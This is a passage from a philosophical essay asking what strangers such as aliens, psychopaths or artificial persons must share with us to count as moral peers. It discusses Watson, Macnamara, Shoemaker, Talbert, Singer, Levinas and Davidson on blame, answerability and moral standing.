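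So if I recognise the oath-keeper as a person, I include her in a "we", and I seem to be making a mistake if she has none of the intentions I include her in. But which intentions does she need? Sellars says that community intentions supply the principles and standards we live by, "above all, those which make meaningful discourse and rationality itself possible". The phrase "above all" puts the norms of discourse first but implies there are others.

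Sellars can hardly have meant a community's whole moral code. If he had, two human societies that disagreed about debt or marriage would be unable to recognise each other's members as persons, and dolphins and Martians would be odd examples to choose. Perhaps he meant only the norms of discourse, such as standing by what one asserts and withdrawing it when someone shows that it is false. The oath-keeper would easily pass that test, and Sellars's view would be close to Habermas's. But these norms seem too limited to make a network of rights and duties, since a creature could follow them all while arguing with me and then kill me.

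The passage doesn't settle the matter. The most sensible reading is probably that persons must share some intentions about how they will treat one another outside conversation, though far fewer than a whole moral code. Sharing intentions doesn't require sharing values, because people can have the same intention for different reasons. Two neighbours might both say "we shall not fight", one because God commands it and the other because she likes quiet, and agree on almost nothing else.

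Sellars also says that to think in this way is "not to classify or explain, but to rehearse an intention". This makes recognition partly something we do, so we can extend it without proof that the newcomer already shares our intentions. When parents tell a child who bites that "we don't bite", they are drawing her into an intention she doesn't yet have. We might do the same with a Martian, though presumably not indefinitely if its behaviour didn't change.

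### Watson and the reach of blame

Sellars was writing about persons in general, but the literature on blame makes a more detailed case that moral dealings need common ground. In Cato Unbound's *Talking To and Talking At* (2011), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus compares two teachers. Both may have students who never get the point, but one teacher is addressing her students and the other is only talking at his. If the second teacher insists that his students have reasons to accept what he says because there are good reasons for it, he is covering up that he talks to satisfy himself. Gaus thinks that when we invoke morality to stop someone, we can nearly always address them, because we share a moral order with people who are reasonable and well-meaning enough. Outside such an order, our criticism might be correct and still resemble the second teacher's lecture.

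Gary Watson's essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*, first published in 1987, starts from the idea that we regard people as responsible not only by believing something about them but also by responding to them, as when we embrace them, make an obscene gesture or demand an apology. Watson then asks what such responses require of the person they are aimed at. We partly exempt small children, for instance, even though scolding them often has an effect. Wang's *The Communication Argument and the Pluralist Challenge* quotes his explanation that resentment loses its point as moral address when the other person's moral understanding is too limited. Smith's *Gary Watson* quotes his general conclusion: "The boundaries of moral responsibility are the boundaries of intelligible moral address."

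Moral address needs a good deal of background to be intelligible. Wallace, following McKenna, compares it to speaking a language. Conduct expresses good or ill will within patterns that both sides know, much as sounds have meaning within a language. In some houses it is an insult to keep your shoes on, and a visitor who doesn't know the custom will not intend the insult or understand the reproach. A stranger who shared none of our patterns would be in the same position about everything.

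Watson tested this idea on Robert Harris, whose murders the first section described. Harris and his brother had taken the two boys' car to use in a bank robbery. Harris promised to leave the boys some money, and one of them wished him luck. After the killings, Harris jeered at his brother for being too sickened to eat and suggested posing as policemen to break the news to the families. Other prisoners on death row planned a party for the day he died. Harris could talk, but Watson remarks that "not all communication is dialogue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that conversational accounts of responsibility are partly forward-looking, because they treat people as candidates for responsibility if we might have fruitful moral exchanges with them. There seemed to be no prospect of such an exchange with Harris.

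The problem is clearest when someone becomes like Harris gradually. A robber who would be ashamed if his mother found out can still be morally addressed, so he is responsible for the robbery. Suppose he stops caring what his mother thinks, then whether the guards get hurt, and finally about anyone at all. At each stage he gets worse and is less likely to respond to blame. If people are responsible only while they can be morally addressed, he eventually becomes too wicked to blame. This is a reductio, an argument that refutes a theory by showing that it leads to an absurd result.

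*Moral responsibility and evil* describes a related paradox. The more extreme the evil, the more we want to blame the person who did it, and the more we doubt that any sane and responsible person could have done it. The proposed solution is to separate whether a person is answerable to others for an action from whether the action is attributable to him. Harris's cruelty could then be attributable to him, and make him a cruel man, even if nobody could bring him to answer for it. We could likewise call an alien's conduct cruel before we knew whether there was any point in accusing it. But this doesn't make Harris or the alien a moral peer, because a peer has to be answerable.

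The reductio counts more directly against the demand for shared values than against Watson's view. If a moral peer must share our basic values, a person can leave the moral community simply by giving up those values, and will then be beyond accusation.

### The argument from communication

Watson moved rather quickly from the idea that blame is a kind of address to a conclusion about who can be responsible. In *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, Macnamara (2015) supplies the intermediate steps in what she calls the argument from communication. The argument concludes that responsible agents need moral competence, which includes not just the ability to reason but also the ability to appreciate the force of the morally relevant features of a situation.

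1. A morally responsible agent is someone who is eligible for blame.
2. Blame, in the form of resentment or indignation, is a message addressed to the wrongdoer in particular.
3. So anyone eligible for blame must be eligible to be the addressee of that message.
4. An eligible addressee must have the capacities needed to give the message the response it seeks.
5. Blame seeks a sincere acknowledgement of fault, which typically means feeling guilty and showing it by apologising and making amends.
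6. Responding in this way requires moral competence, including the capacity to feel guilt.
7. So a morally responsible agent must have moral competence.

The second step relies on the difference between broadcasting and addressing. When Macnamara tells her children to clean their rooms, she wants them to do it because she said so. If their grandmother overhears and cleans the rooms instead, Macnamara's demand has not been met. The fourth step is a general point about roles. Someone who cannot make a promise cannot be a groom, and someone who cannot fly cannot comply with a demand to fly.

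One might object to the second step that people often resent others in silence, and a silent feeling doesn't seem to be a message to anyone. Macnamara replies that a message is different from the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign is already a message while it is still in the garage. This reply is convincing for signs, since people make them to be put up, but less obviously so for feelings. She therefore needs the further claim, which Wang reports, that resentment has the function of getting wrongdoers to acknowledge their fault.

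The argument requires a moral peer to be capable of guilt, but whether it also requires her to share our values depends on what she must be able to feel guilty about. The oath-keeper would feel terrible guilt if she broke her oath. If a general capacity for guilt is enough, she qualifies, and the argument does not support the demand for shared values. But our complaint is about the child, and someone who could feel guilty only about oaths could not sincerely acknowledge it. So it seems that she must at least be able to see the child's death as counting against what she did. This comes closer to requiring shared values, but she need only be able to care about the death, and she might come to do so only after a long argument.

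Wallace requires less than Macnamara. He holds that a person must understand that blame calls for guilt and amends but need not feel the guilt, because people often know what they ought to feel without feeling it. This is not quite an objection to Macnamara, since someone who feels no guilt today may still be capable of it. The two views differ on a being that understood guilt thoroughly but could not feel it. Such a being might apologise, compensate its victims and never repeat the offence. The victims would miss knowing that it minded, but it seems harsh to say that nobody could hold it responsible.

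Wang raises a different difficulty, which is that blame plausibly has more than one aim. We may blame someone to stand up for the victim or to show bystanders what we won't accept, and neither aim requires a wrongdoer who can feel guilt. If so, blaming someone who can't respond need not be pointless. Wang thinks the best repair is to let the function of blame vary with the context, and mentions Manuel Vargas's suggestion that responsible agency is "patchy", so that someone may have it in one setting and lack it in another. This fits strangers rather well. The oath-keeper may respond fully to blame about debts and promises but hardly at all to blame about rescues. We would then have to ask what she shares with us topic by topic. But equal standing doesn't seem to vary by topic. If she asks why we think a life matters more than an oath, we owe her an answer, even though she hardly responds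 to blame on that subject.

### Three replies about Harris

In *The limits of evil and the role of moral address*, McKenna (1998) accepts Watson's idea of moral address. But he takes Harris's mockery as proof that Harris understood our values, which a frightening animal could not do, and so had the capacity that responsibility requires. According to Wallace, McKenna adds that we owe it to Harris's victims to blame him, even if we do so with compassion.

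If this is right, blame requires both sides to understand the "shared framework", but nobody has to endorse it. That seriously weakens the demand for shared values. Harris seems to have known quite well why his brother felt sick, though mockery alone may be poor evidence of understanding, since people make fun of accents in languages they can't speak.

A better answer comes from Harris's life. His father beat him, his mother came to hate him, and other inmates raped him in a youth detention centre. But his sister remembered him as the most sensitive of the ten children, a boy who cried at the cinema when hunters shot Bambi's mother. Watson reports that in his last years Harris was capable of friendship and remorse, and moments before his execution he mouthed "I'm sorry" to the father of one of the boys. So Harris was a lapsed member of the moral community who had once had the ordinary concerns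 and had not entirely lost them. A newcomer who had never had them might understand them only as a historian understands a dead religion, and Harris's case doesn't show whether that would be enough to make the newcomer a moral peer.

Wallace thinks we may stop addressing Harris and still think him blameworthy. His example is a persistent cheat whom other children drop from their baseball games. They drop him because he won't follow the rules, not because they think he is ineligible to play. They couldn't accuse him of refusing to follow the rules unless the rules applied to him. Wallace calls this exclusion rather than exemption, because the children stop pressing demands that still apply.

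He suggests that the emotion behind exclusion is moral disgust, which he counts as a reactive attitude with its own message, "we won't deal with you anymore". The disgust comes in degrees and can fade if the wrongdoer shows that they have taken in the earlier demands. In one of his examples, Cassandra discovers that her friend and colleague Carol has taken bribes for ten years and thinks that doing so is morally justified. Cassandra still regards Carol as a good person who has reasoned badly, but can't help keeping her distance.

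Shared values might more plausibly be a condition for continuing to deal with someone than for holding them accountable, which requires only that the person could have met our demands. But exclusion is appropriate for people who knowingly break the rules, and most strangers don't know the rules at first. If a boy from a country without baseball picks up the ball and runs home with it, he isn't cheating, and the others should explain the game to him before they send him away.

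Disgust is also an unreliable way to judge strangers. Wallace acknowledges that people have directed it at immigrants and at people of other races and sexual orientations who had done nothing to deserve it. He discusses a study by Jones and Fitness in which easily disgusted people rated suspects in crime stories as more likely to be guilty and favoured longer sentences. He replies that anger is also linked to biased judgement and we still need it, but he wants people to use disgust sparingly, and only after blame has failed. By that standard, being repelled by a newcomer's values is not enough reason to shut it out if blame has not yet failed.

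The third reply is that resentment may not be a form of address at all. In *Once More to the Limits of Evil*, Van Schoelandt (2020) proposes to find out what responsibility requires by asking when resentment is fitting. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and a hurricane can be dangerous without understanding anything. Resentment represents its object as having shown too little regard for someone, which is true only of a being that was able to understand what was at stake. Any wish to tell the wrongdoer so is secondary, and people often resent the dead. Van Schoelandt also points out that many people responsible for terrible evil are as impervious to us as a monster would be, so we can't tell who is responsible by asking whom we could get through to.

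This seems the most satisfying of the three replies. It explains why we exempt a toddler but not Harris, although neither will give us a proper answer. The test is what Harris could understand when he fired the rifle, and his contempt on death row does not change that. For a newcomer, the test is whether it could have understood what made its action wrong, even if it did not share our values at the time.

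Smith also uses a case about two coffee shops to separate responsibility from address. Your competitor next door runs out of pastries, is rude to his customers and goes out of business. You hold him responsible for his failure, though you hoped for it and never felt inclined to urge him to do better. Smith concludes that address typically accompanies holding people responsible but isn't part of what it is. In his view, we hold someone responsible when we note that they did harm without justification or excuse, and keep this in mind as we decide how far to trust them. The shopkeeper was foolish rather than wicked, so a defender of Watson could say that the example is about a different kind of responsibility. But the point about trust is useful, because we rely on people largely by knowing what they care about. If the oath-keeper's concerns are unlike ours, we have reason to be careful about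 leaving her in charge of children near a river, but that isn't a reason to deny that she is our equal.

These last two accounts show that we can judge and resent people who will never answer, but being a moral peer takes more than being someone we can fittingly resent. We can resent the dead, for example, though they can't accuse us of anything. If peers must be able to make moral claims on each other, communication matters to being a peer even if it doesn't matter to being blameworthy, and Watson was right about more than his critics allow.

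### Shared nature and exchanging places

Another version of the view requires a common nature instead of common values. In *The Shylock Syndrome* (2016), the bioethicists David Lawrence, César Palacios-González and John Harris consider persons from other planets and artificially intelligent persons. They doubt we can safely assume that our reasons for respecting and tolerating other humans would extend to artificial persons, and that artificial persons would have similar reasons to treat us as mattering in our own right. The assumption is natural for both kinds of person, but in their view artificial persons might have a nature so unlike ours that they and we could not live peacefully in the same territory.

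The title recalls *The Merchant of Venice*, in which Shylock argues that a Jew, like a Christian, has eyes and hands, bleeds when pricked and dies when poisoned. He is appealing to a nature he shares with his enemies, so a being that couldn't bleed or die would need a different argument.

The exchange of roles offers one way to turn this view into a claim about duties. You and I ought to pull each other out of a river, and the arrangement is fair because either of us could fall in. We often test whether a rule is fair by asking people to imagine changing places. But a being that can't drown, starve or grow old can never be in my place, and I may never be in its place either. If mutual duties depend on being able to change places, that being and I would have none to each other.

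As it stands, this argument rules out too many duties. If duties held only between parties who could really change places, much of human morality would be lost, including men's duties to pregnant women and the duties of people born with sight to people born blind. If the parties only have to be able to imagine changing places, a being that can't drown might still be able to do that, and the requirement becomes one of understanding. Mutual duties also don't have to be the same on both sides. An artificial person might have a duty to me not to hold my head under water, while I had a duty to it not to erase its memories. Each of us would need to have something at stake that the other could damage.

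The argument works better as an account of motives. People who may need rescuing have a selfish reason to keep up the practice of rescue, in addition to any moral one. If one side will never need the other's help, it lacks that selfish reason, and the weaker side has to rely on its goodwill. So common vulnerability probably makes mutual duties much more secure, even if it isn't what makes them binding.

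The worry about coexistence doesn't show that the newcomers would fall short as moral peers either. Suppose one people needs air so hot that it would kill the other. They would have to live apart, but they could respect each other completely, and to divide the land fairly they would have to make claims, listen to claims and keep their bargain. A conflict of values would be worse. If, for example, the newcomers believed they had a duty to exterminate us, we would have to fight them, but we would also think they were doing us a terrible wrong, which we don't think about a virus.

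### What is left of the view

The replies to Watson show that someone can reject our basic values and remain accountable to us, provided they could understand what they rejected. But a moral peer must share more with us than the ability to explain itself. The anthropologist who can describe every rule in the village but intends to keep none of them is not yet dealing with the villagers as one of them. Sellars's and Macnamara's accounts both suggest that a peer must be able to treat another's claim as a reason to act, and to mind having ignored it. A being that could keep an agreement because it had made one, and accept that it owed us an answer when it broke one, would share this much with us even if it valued almost nothing else we value. The oath-keeper qualifies, since she cares most about keeping her word.

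This is a much weaker requirement than the view started with. The view's defenders can still appeal to the point about lapsed members, because everyone in these examples who understands our values without living by them grew up among people who had them. If nobody can grasp a moral concern without having felt it at some time, the capacity that McKenna and Van Schoelandt rely on would depend on shared values, and a complete stranger would not have it.

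## Views on which neither agreement nor moral discussion is required

A stranger who couldn't grasp our moral concerns at all couldn't treat any claim of ours as a reason for anything. Some philosophers think we could still blame it for what it did to us. Others think we could owe it a great deal even if blame, argument and apology meant nothing to it. A person could accept either view without the other, because the first is about the stranger's responsibility for its actions and the second is about our obligations to it.

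The debate about blame has mostly been about psychopaths. Philosophers usually imagine an idealised psychopath who reasons well, knows what hurts people, and can't see anyone else's pain as a reason not to cause it. Laboratory studies bear on how closely real people with the diagnosis fit this picture. An alien or a machine might be like the idealised psychopath without anything having gone wrong with it.

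### Shoemaker, Smith and the carnations

The central exchange took place in the journal *Ethics*. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argued that people hold one another responsible in three ways, and that the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon and others had treated attributability and answerability as the same thing and neglected accountability. Angela Smith (2012), in a reply with the same title, explains Shoemaker's three terms. An action is attributable to you if it shows what sort of person you are, so that we can call you generous or cowardly because of it. You are answerable for it if we can ask what reasons you took to justify it. You are accountable for it if we may get angry with you, shame you or do something worse because you violated a demand that defines our relationship.

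Shoemaker illustrates the difference between answerability and accountability with two stories about a marriage. In one, George gives Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary, however heavily she hints. Eventually she stops hinting and is merely disappointed in him. In the other, she discovers that he has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is accountable for the affairs but only answerable for the carnations.

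Smith thinks answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. You are responsible for whatever reflects your own judgements about reasons, because it makes sense to ask you to justify it. It makes no sense to ask you to justify your height or your heartbeat. Suppose we call Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital, then learn that he has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. We take the word back, and Smith's explanation is that Joe isn't answerable for what kept him at home. Martha might one day lose her temper over George's carnations and ask why he bothers. Her resentment wouldn't change the kind of responsibility he bears, since he is the same man giving the same flowers. The affairs deserve a stronger reaction because they are worse.

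Being answerable in this sense requires much less than Rini's condition does. Even a robber who only wanted money is answerable, because he took that to be a reason to rob.

Perhaps one can be answerable without having an answer to give. Shoemaker objects that demanding justification is a form of communication, so it is pointless to demand it from someone who, as he is, can offer no reasons. His example is a mother who still cares about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, sides with Smith, drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that "Why?" can be a proper question even when the answer is that there was no reason. You can sensibly ask Hubbs, but not a puppy, to justify wrecking your couch. This could apply to the machine that always gives the verdict we would give but can say nothing in its support. If its verdicts reflected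 its own judgements, it would be answerable for them even though it could not give reasons for them.

### The anthropologist and the plants

Shoemaker's account of accountability requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is among those who hold that a being can fail to respect us without disrespecting us, because disrespect requires being able to understand the norm one violates. His paper describes aliens whose moral reasons humans cannot appreciate, which puts us in the psychopath's position.

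Baxter (2017), in *Valuing Others*, discusses such a case, which he credits to the philosopher Neil Levy. An anthropologist lives among aliens who value plants as we value people. He knows this, and he knows that their plants, like ours, have no nervous system or feelings. He cuts some samples anyway, and the aliens think he has done something dreadful.

Baxter distinguishes being oblivious to a reason from being impervious to it. Someone who offers a recovering alcoholic a drink without knowing her history is oblivious. The anthropologist is impervious. He knows the facts and what the aliens make of them, but can't see the plants as giving him a reason to put the knife away. Baxter concludes that he isn't responsible for the wrong they accuse him of. If the aliens are mistaken about plants, there was no such wrong, and if they are right, he was unable to respond to that reason through no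 fault of his own. Baxter thinks psychopaths are in the same position toward everyone except themselves.

He adds that the anthropologist may still be responsible for disregarding the aliens' feelings. Baxter sets this aside because psychopaths have no such concern for anyone, but it may be the part of the case that most helps us think about strangers. The anthropologist can't sincerely apologise to a plant, but he can apologise to the aliens and stop doing what upsets them. We could likewise keep our feet off the sofa because Rini's sofa-guarding machines mind. So a visitor can miss a whole class of moral reasons and still be accountable to those who recognise them, provided it sees that those individuals matter.

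Baxter's other examples are harder to accept. A woman from our time travels to a future in which everyone regards eating animals with horror, and secretly eats the chicken sandwiches she brought with her. A man from an ancient slave-owning culture arrives in our time, learns that we reject his view of other races, dismisses this as a quirk, and treats people appallingly. Baxter thinks neither of them is responsible, at least at first, though he concedes that this becomes less plausible the longer they stay without adjusting. But it is hard to believe that the man is not responsible, even on his first day. His victims would resent him, and it would be odd to tell them that their resentment was a mistake because he sincerely thought so little of them.

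Talbert (2012), in *Accountability, Aliens, and Psychopaths*, defended the view that such resentment can be justified, in reply to Shoemaker. He had given his main argument in 2008. He argued that a psychopath who knowingly hurts me to get something he wants implicitly judges that my pain is no reason to stop, even if he has no thought about my moral standing. Talbert thinks that acting on such a judgement can express contempt, and that this is enough for blame.

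Scanlon, like Van Schoelandt, rejects the idea that blame is essentially communication. Macnamara reports that Scanlon grants that expressing blame to someone who can't appreciate it may be pointless, but doesn't think this makes the blame itself inappropriate. Other philosophers on this side of the debate regard blame as a protest.

### Psychlops and the cheerful psychopath

Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, arranges the main positions along a line.

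| Who holds it | Can a psychopath be cruel? | May we hold him accountable? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanlon, Angela Smith, Talbert | Yes | Yes |
| Gary Watson, in 2011 | Yes | No |
| Dana Nelkin, in 2015 | No | No |

In *The Trouble with Psychopaths*, Watson thinks psychopaths can be cruel because they can reflect on the pain they cause and wholeheartedly endorse causing it. But holding someone accountable means making moral demands of him, and psychopaths lack the capacity for "moral reciprocity or mutual recognition" that would give such demands a point.

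Watson imagines a creature, Psychlops, that poses a problem for the view that an implicit judgement is enough for blame. Psychlops can judge that something tastes good, that this counts in favour of eating it, and that an action will get it something tasty. It has no other practical thoughts. If it eats you, it has in a sense judged that your death doesn't matter, but Watson calls it ferocious rather than malicious. Nelkin asks why a psychopath should be any different, if he is equally unable to see your interests as reasons.

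Talbert answers, as Watson suggested one might, that psychopaths have far more sophisticated minds and live among us as colleagues, relatives and rivals. Sophistication can't be the whole answer. If Psychlops became a brilliant planner and opened a restaurant to trap people and eat them, still caring only about flavour, it would be much more dangerous but not obviously more malicious. Watson's other observation seems more important: psychopaths can oppose other people's aims just because those people have them. Someone who ruins your wedding to see you cry has an attitude towards you, while a creature that tramples through it to reach the food may have none. If this difference is what matters, an extremely intelligent but merely indifferent alien might be no more blameworthy than Psychlops, and a less intelligent one that enjoyed tormenting us might deserve our resentment. Talbert would disagree,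 since he thinks indifference is enough for blame in a being that generally acts by weighing reasons.

Nelkin argues, by comparison with kindness, that even enjoying other people's pain isn't enough to make someone cruel. She imagines someone with no moral understanding who likes beer, cigarettes, car chases and seeing people have a good time. He may even enjoy causing their pleasure. He isn't kind, she says, because he does nothing for anyone's sake. By the same standard, someone who enjoys causing pain isn't cruel unless he also makes a judgement with moral content, such as that his victim's moral standing is not a good enough reason to stop.

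Talbert grants the symmetry but thinks Nelkin has made the man needlessly seedy. In his version, the man enjoys poetry, opera and good wine, likes providing them to others, and does people lasting good by doing so. He still doesn't love anyone, but something like gratitude would not be out of place. When a stranger who has helped us says we needn't thank him because it was a pleasure, we may well believe him and still feel grateful. Talbert could also have questioned the symmetry, since we seem to demand more of a person before we call him kind than before we call him callous. A factory owner who never thinks about the people downstream may be callous when his waste poisons them, but he isn't kind if his dam happens to save them from a flood.

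Talbert also argues that Nelkin's reasoning would excuse too many people. Suppose two people injure you to get what they want, without considering whether this is justified. One of them could have seen that it was wrong, but the other is a psychopath and could not. Nelkin says that blameworthy indifference involves being aware of something and still not caring. But the person who could have seen the wrong was not aware of it either. So either blame requires actual awareness, in which case many ordinary wrongdoers would not be blameworthy, or Nelkin has to explain why an ability that nobody used makes such a difference.

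Many philosophers defend the requirement of moral competence by appealing to fairness. They argue that it is unreasonable to expect people to avoid wrongs they can't recognise, and unfair to make them suffer for failing to. A nurse who never glances at a patient's monitor is at fault because she could have read it, while a visitor who can't read it is not. This is a strong reason not to penalise a psychopath, but a weaker reason for telling his victim not to be angry. Talbert suggests that even if resentment, strictly speaking, implies that the wrongdoer could have understood, a closely related emotion implies only that a rational being deliberately set itself against us without justification. Ramirez, in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, also allows for hostile attitudes without moral responsibility, but goes further, arguing that psychopaths' choices can express hateful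 or contemptible values and so merit scorn and even punishment.

Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, argues that psychopaths are much less blameworthy because of limits on what they can intend. Intending to harm a person as a person requires understanding what persons are and what makes them valuable. Levy thinks psychopaths lack this understanding, so when they injure someone, their action expresses at most what ours expresses when we injure an animal that isn't a person. The argument is easier to accept about an alien. If an alien shot a hiker as a hunter shoots a deer, without understanding that the hiker was a person, we would be horrified, but the shooting would not express a low opinion of persons, because the alien had not formed any opinion of them.

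Accountability may also depend less on discussion than either side assumes. In a review of Shoemaker's 2015 book *Responsibility from the Margins*, Talbert (2016) reports Shoemaker's view that it may be unfitting to criticise adults with mild intellectual disabilities for poor moral judgement, but entirely fitting to demand that they feel what they have done to someone, because they can. They might explain their reasons poorly and still take the other person's complaint to heart. They are a better example of accountability without moral discussion than psychopaths are, because calling them accountable doesn't stretch the meaning of the word. But they do grasp a moral claim when someone puts it to them, through feeling rather than argument.

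If Talbert is right about psychopaths, we may blame a being that has no grasp of moral reasons. It doesn't follow that its moral judgement is any good, or that it has equal standing with us in working out what people may demand of each other. A psychopath may shout "That's not fair!" when someone cheats him. We may owe him his money back, but if he can't see anyone else's interests as a reason, he is only using our word to object to something he dislikes.

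### Beings that can suffer but cannot argue

People don't blame a week-old baby for anything, but they still think it is wrong to hurt one. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that a grown horse or dog is a "more conversable animal" than a month-old baby. He concluded that what matters is whether a creature can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk.

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argues that we should give equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. A stone has no interests, because nothing we do can affect its welfare. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road, because it will suffer if we kick it. So if a mouse and a philosopher would suffer equally, their suffering matters equally. The philosopher may suffer more, for instance by dreading the kick for a week beforehand, but then the kick matters more because of the extra suffering, not because the philosopher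 can object to it.

Rawls can include babies because their moral powers will develop later, but this reasoning doesn't cover people whose cognitive disabilities are so severe that they will never develop those powers. Rawls acknowledged this difficulty in *A Theory of Justice* and left it unresolved. The philosopher Eva Kittay has written about it as the mother of Sesha, who cannot speak. Kittay rejects ranking people by their mental capacities, and objects strongly to comparisons between people like her daughter and intelligent animals. She argues that Sesha has moral standing because she is some mother's child, and so belongs to the relationships in which human beings care for each other. Kittay and Singer disagree about where moral standing comes from, but neither thinks it requires discussing ethics.

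Calling Sesha a moral patient and not a moral peer doesn't mean that her pain or her life counts for less, though it can sound like an insult. If "peer" meant only someone whose claims count as much as anyone's, she would be a peer, and so would a baby. But Sesha can't press those claims herself, criticise other people's conduct or answer for her own. Her mother or a court-appointed guardian can press them for her, because people who live with her know what she enjoys and what distresses her. An alien we couldn't talk to might have equally strong claims, but nobody would know enough about it to press them.

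The appeal to sentience therefore succeeds against the view that we owe nothing to beings outside the conversation, but neither Rini nor Rawls says that. Sentience doesn't make a being accountable or a good judge of moral questions. And if Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that a being with no feelings could have both of Rawls's moral powers, sentience isn't necessary for being a peer either.

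### Levinas and the claim that comes first

The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas would have objected to asking about sentience first. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), he complains that philosophers try to understand other people by fitting them into categories of their own. He thinks that when I meet someone face to face, I am under an obligation before I have understood anything about them. By "the face" he means the way another person confronts me as someone I could harm and forbids me to do it. I don't first establish that someone is rational or sentient and then deduce that I mustn't kill them. I also don't wait to see whether they will treat me equally well, since Levinas told an interviewer that reciprocity is the other person's affair.

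If this is right, there is already something wrong with asking what strangers must have in common with us before we treat them as equals, because we make ourselves the standard and withhold equal treatment until we have judged them by it.

Levinas was thinking of human beings. He wrote affectionately about Bobby, a stray dog that greeted him and his fellow prisoners of war with delight when the people around them treated them as less than human. But when interviewers asked him in 1986 whether animals have faces in his sense, he hesitated and said he didn't know whether a snake has one.

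David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh have extended the argument to machines. Most philosophers pick a property, such as reason or sentience, and ask who has it. In *The Machine Question* (2012), Gunkel points out that philosophers have not agreed on which property matters or how to define it, and that nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly. Whoever decides which beings count also exercises power over those excluded. In *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), Coeckelbergh suggests that moral standing grows out of how we live with and talk about other beings. A pig that has a name and sleeps in the kitchen is usually treated better than a numbered pig in a shed, although their nervous systems are alike.

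People often do behave this way. But the pig in the shed can suffer just as much as the pig in the kitchen, and most people who notice this think it is a reason to treat the pig in the shed better. They wouldn't conclude that it lacks standing because nobody has named it.

Steve Torrance makes this kind of objection in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics* (2014). He calls himself a realist because he thinks that a being's moral status depends closely on whether it can consciously experience satisfaction and suffering, and that this is a fact about the being whatever people think of it. He accepts that people may well come to treat artificial agents as having moral standing if they appear to be conscious. But people could be wrong, and might make sacrifices for machines that feel nothing or ignore real suffering in a machine that doesn't seem conscious. If social agreement settled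 the matter, nobody could make either mistake. Torrance thinks it is science's task to find out what features an artificial being would need to have such experiences.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can reply that scientists have no view from outside all relationships either, and that a test of consciousness will reflect its designers' assumptions. This is a fair warning about our methods, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to discover. Whole societies once agreed that slaves had no claims on their owners, but the slaves had those claims all along.

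Levinas should side with Torrance on this point. If another being's claim binds me whether or not I acknowledge it, the claim can't consist in my acknowledgement or my society's. But without some fact about the other being, it is hard to say which things have such claims on us. The sofa-guarding machines could report that a sofa confronts them and forbids them to harm it. To explain their mistake, we would have to cite some fact about sofas, most obviously that they can't feel.

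Levinas's argument still gives a good reason not to make strangers prove their case while we go on hurting them. It also gives a stranger part of what a moral peer has, because Levinas thinks that others call my conduct into question and that I must answer them. But he deliberately doesn't require them to answer to me. Talbert's psychopath has the other part, since I can blame him but he can't morally criticize me.

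Putting the two parts together does not seem to be enough to make a moral peer, though the law comes close to doing this with psychopaths. It punishes them for their crimes and gives them the same right as anyone else to sue, make contracts and defend themselves in court. The practical reason is that few people would trust a government to sort its citizens by moral competence. That reason might extend to an alien that could suffer and that deliberately harmed us, and such an alien would have a claim to decent treatment in any case. But if it couldn't understand that anyone besides itself was making a claim, we could not work out with it what we owed each other. We would have to decide that ourselves and hope that we had understood what was good for it.

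## Whether one can understand a moral view without sharing much of it

Rini requires a newcomer to give reasons we can understand, while on the rival view it must share our basic values. If nobody could understand a moral view without already sharing most of it, these requirements would be the same, because any newcomer who met Rini's would also share our values. Some philosophers have argued that understanding does depend on something close to that much agreement. Others think we understand our moral opponents perfectly well, and that we could hardly call them opponents if we didn't.

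Suppose an interpreter lives among aliens whose language nobody has translated before. She can already talk with them about food, tools and the weather, and now she wants to know whether they have a word for "wrong". One candidate is "vorn". She describes 100 actions that people at home call wrong, such as robbing a neighbour or lying to a patient, and the aliens call 90 of them vorn. They hardly ever apply the word to anything that her own people think innocent. But nobody minds doing what is vorn. The aliens don't apologise for it or get angry about it, and they mention it much as we might mention that someone is left-handed.

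They apply the other word, "tesk", to only ten of the 100 actions, and also to many acts that seem harmless to her, such as waking a sleeper or finishing someone else's sentence. But when an alien does something tesk, the others reproach him. He looks miserable, explains himself and tries to make amends. They excuse him if someone pushed him or if he didn't know what he was doing, and they never reproach infants. They will give up things they badly want rather than do something tesk.

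(The list has to consist of actions we call wrong. On a list that was half innocent actions, a word that matched ours in only ten cases of 100 would be close to its opposite, and "permissible" might be the best translation.)

### Davidson and the principle of charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how we could understand a speaker from scratch, which he called radical interpretation. We can't tell what someone's sentences mean without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what his sentences mean. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, explains how Davidson solves this problem. Suppose a speaker accepts a sentence when the moon is full and rejects it at other times. If we assume he is right about the moon, we can conclude that the sentence means that the moon is full. If he could just as easily be wrong about the moon and everything else, his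 behaviour would fit countless translations.

We can interpret a speaker only by taking most of his beliefs to be true or reasonable. Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, separates two demands in this principle of charity. The first is that the speaker's beliefs and actions be coherent. Nobody can think that Harry is a bachelor without also thinking that he is an unmarried man, and people's actions must mostly make sense given what they want and believe. The second is that the interpreter take the speaker to be responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to. People can still make mistakes, but only if they are right about most things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* gives the example of trees. If another society seemed to disagree with us about many facts about trees, we would begin to suspect that the word we had translated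 as "tree" meant something else.

Davidson thought the same was true of values. An interpreter must "match up your values with mine", he wrote, in enough matters to make the differences meaningful. Two people can disagree about the worth of an action only if they have the same action, and the same aspects of it, in mind. He thought that whatever assures us of this will also reveal standards they share. On this view, we need common ground with people to understand them, and if we understand their words, "we already share their way of life".

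In *Moral Relativism* (1978), the philosopher David Cooper objected to relativists who point to societies with radically different moralities. To describe such a society, the relativist has to identify some of its beliefs as moral, and Cooper argued that we can do this only if those beliefs largely agree with ours. If a people differed from us on every moral question, we would have no grounds for saying that they had a morality at all.

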